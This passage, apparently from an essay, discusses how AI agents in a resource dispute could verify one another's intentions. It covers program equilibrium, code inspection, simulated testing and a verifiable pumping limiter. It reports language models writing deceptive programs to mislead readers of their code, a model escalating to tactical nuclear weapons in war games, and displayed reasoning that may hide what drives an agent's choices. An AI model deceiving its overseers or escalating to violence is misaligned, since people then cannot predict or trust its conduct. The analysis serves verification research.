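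A gap of 40 points might only mean that the model is bad at guessing what other agents think. So the researchers should also show the public record of the game, without the secret instruction or the private reasoning, to another copy of the same model and ask it to guess the other agent's answer. If this observer's guess is 50% and the restrained agent's is 15%, private knowledge probably caused the error. In Madarász's terms, the restrained agent has moved 70% of the way from the observer's estimate to the true chance that it will attack, which is zero, so *r* is 0.7. If the observer also guesses 15%, the error has some other cause.

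Another group of agents should receive secret orders to attack later in the game. If these agents project what they know onto their rivals, they will rate their rivals as more suspicious of them than an observer would. If they also think they look harmless, the problem is probably a general tendency to expect trust.

The researchers could also check whether the belief affects behaviour by letting the agents pay a small fee to explain themselves. Under the strong form of the assumption, agents that think they already look peaceful should pay less often. To test the weak form, the researchers would question both agents again after an explanation to see whether it reassured the recipient as much as the sender expected.

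### Could agents just read each other's code?

North's agent and South's agent are both software, so in principle each could inspect the other. The ministers in the story of A and B had no comparable way to show B their intentions. If inspection worked perfectly, an agent would be right to assume that the other could see its intentions.

Moshe Tennenholtz worked out a version of this idea in 2004, which he called program equilibrium. Instead of choosing moves, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In a single round of Yoder and Haynes's game, each greedy player does better by competing, though both earn more if both cooperate (67 cents each) than if both compete (33 cents each). But both could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, compete." They would then cooperate and earn 67 cents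 each. If one player switched to a different program, the other's program would compete and the player who switched would earn at most 33 cents, so neither has a reason to switch.

The result is much more general. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that programs that read each other's code can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. They can do this in a single interaction, whereas ordinary players would usually need to interact many times.

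The simple program is fragile because it would compete with a partner whose code differed by a single comma. Other versions look for a mathematical proof that the partner will cooperate, which is hard to find for realistic programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* avoids this problem by using language models to interpret code approximately, since they can often identify what a program does without proving it.

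In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs to play against each other with their code in full view. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, but others only maximised the program's own payoff, and some were deceptive. So a model may try to mislead whoever reads its code, even when all of it is visible.

A language model is much harder to read than the programs in these games. The code that runs it is fairly short and looks the same whatever the model tends to do. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, set during training, and researchers can so far interpret only parts of what the weights do. South's agent could therefore read every line of North's code without learning whether North's agent would take the water.

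North could show South its agent's instructions, but an agent may not follow them in every situation. North could also show the agent's reasoning, but that may not reveal what drives its choices. Explanations can even make people overconfident. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had seen explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

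South might learn much more from running a copy of North's agent through many simulated droughts than from diplomacy, provided the tests covered the right conditions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of Payne's games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have badly misjudged it. South's simulations would likewise need to include a date when rationing begins.

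Openness can also harm the agent that offers it. A negotiating agent that reveals its instructions may reveal the worst price it would accept, and one that proves it will never retaliate may invite the treatment GPT-5.2 received. Openness also doesn't always make bargaining friendlier. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), pairs of agents running the same model made take-it-or-leave-it offers in 17 of 30 negotiations when they had full information, but in only 5 of 30 when their information was coarse.

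North may not need to make its whole agent readable. It could put a short program between the agent and the pumps that limits pumping to 10 units a day, and let South read that program and check that it is running. South would still not know the agent's goals, but it could be sure that a two-day pause was not the start of an attempt to seize the water.
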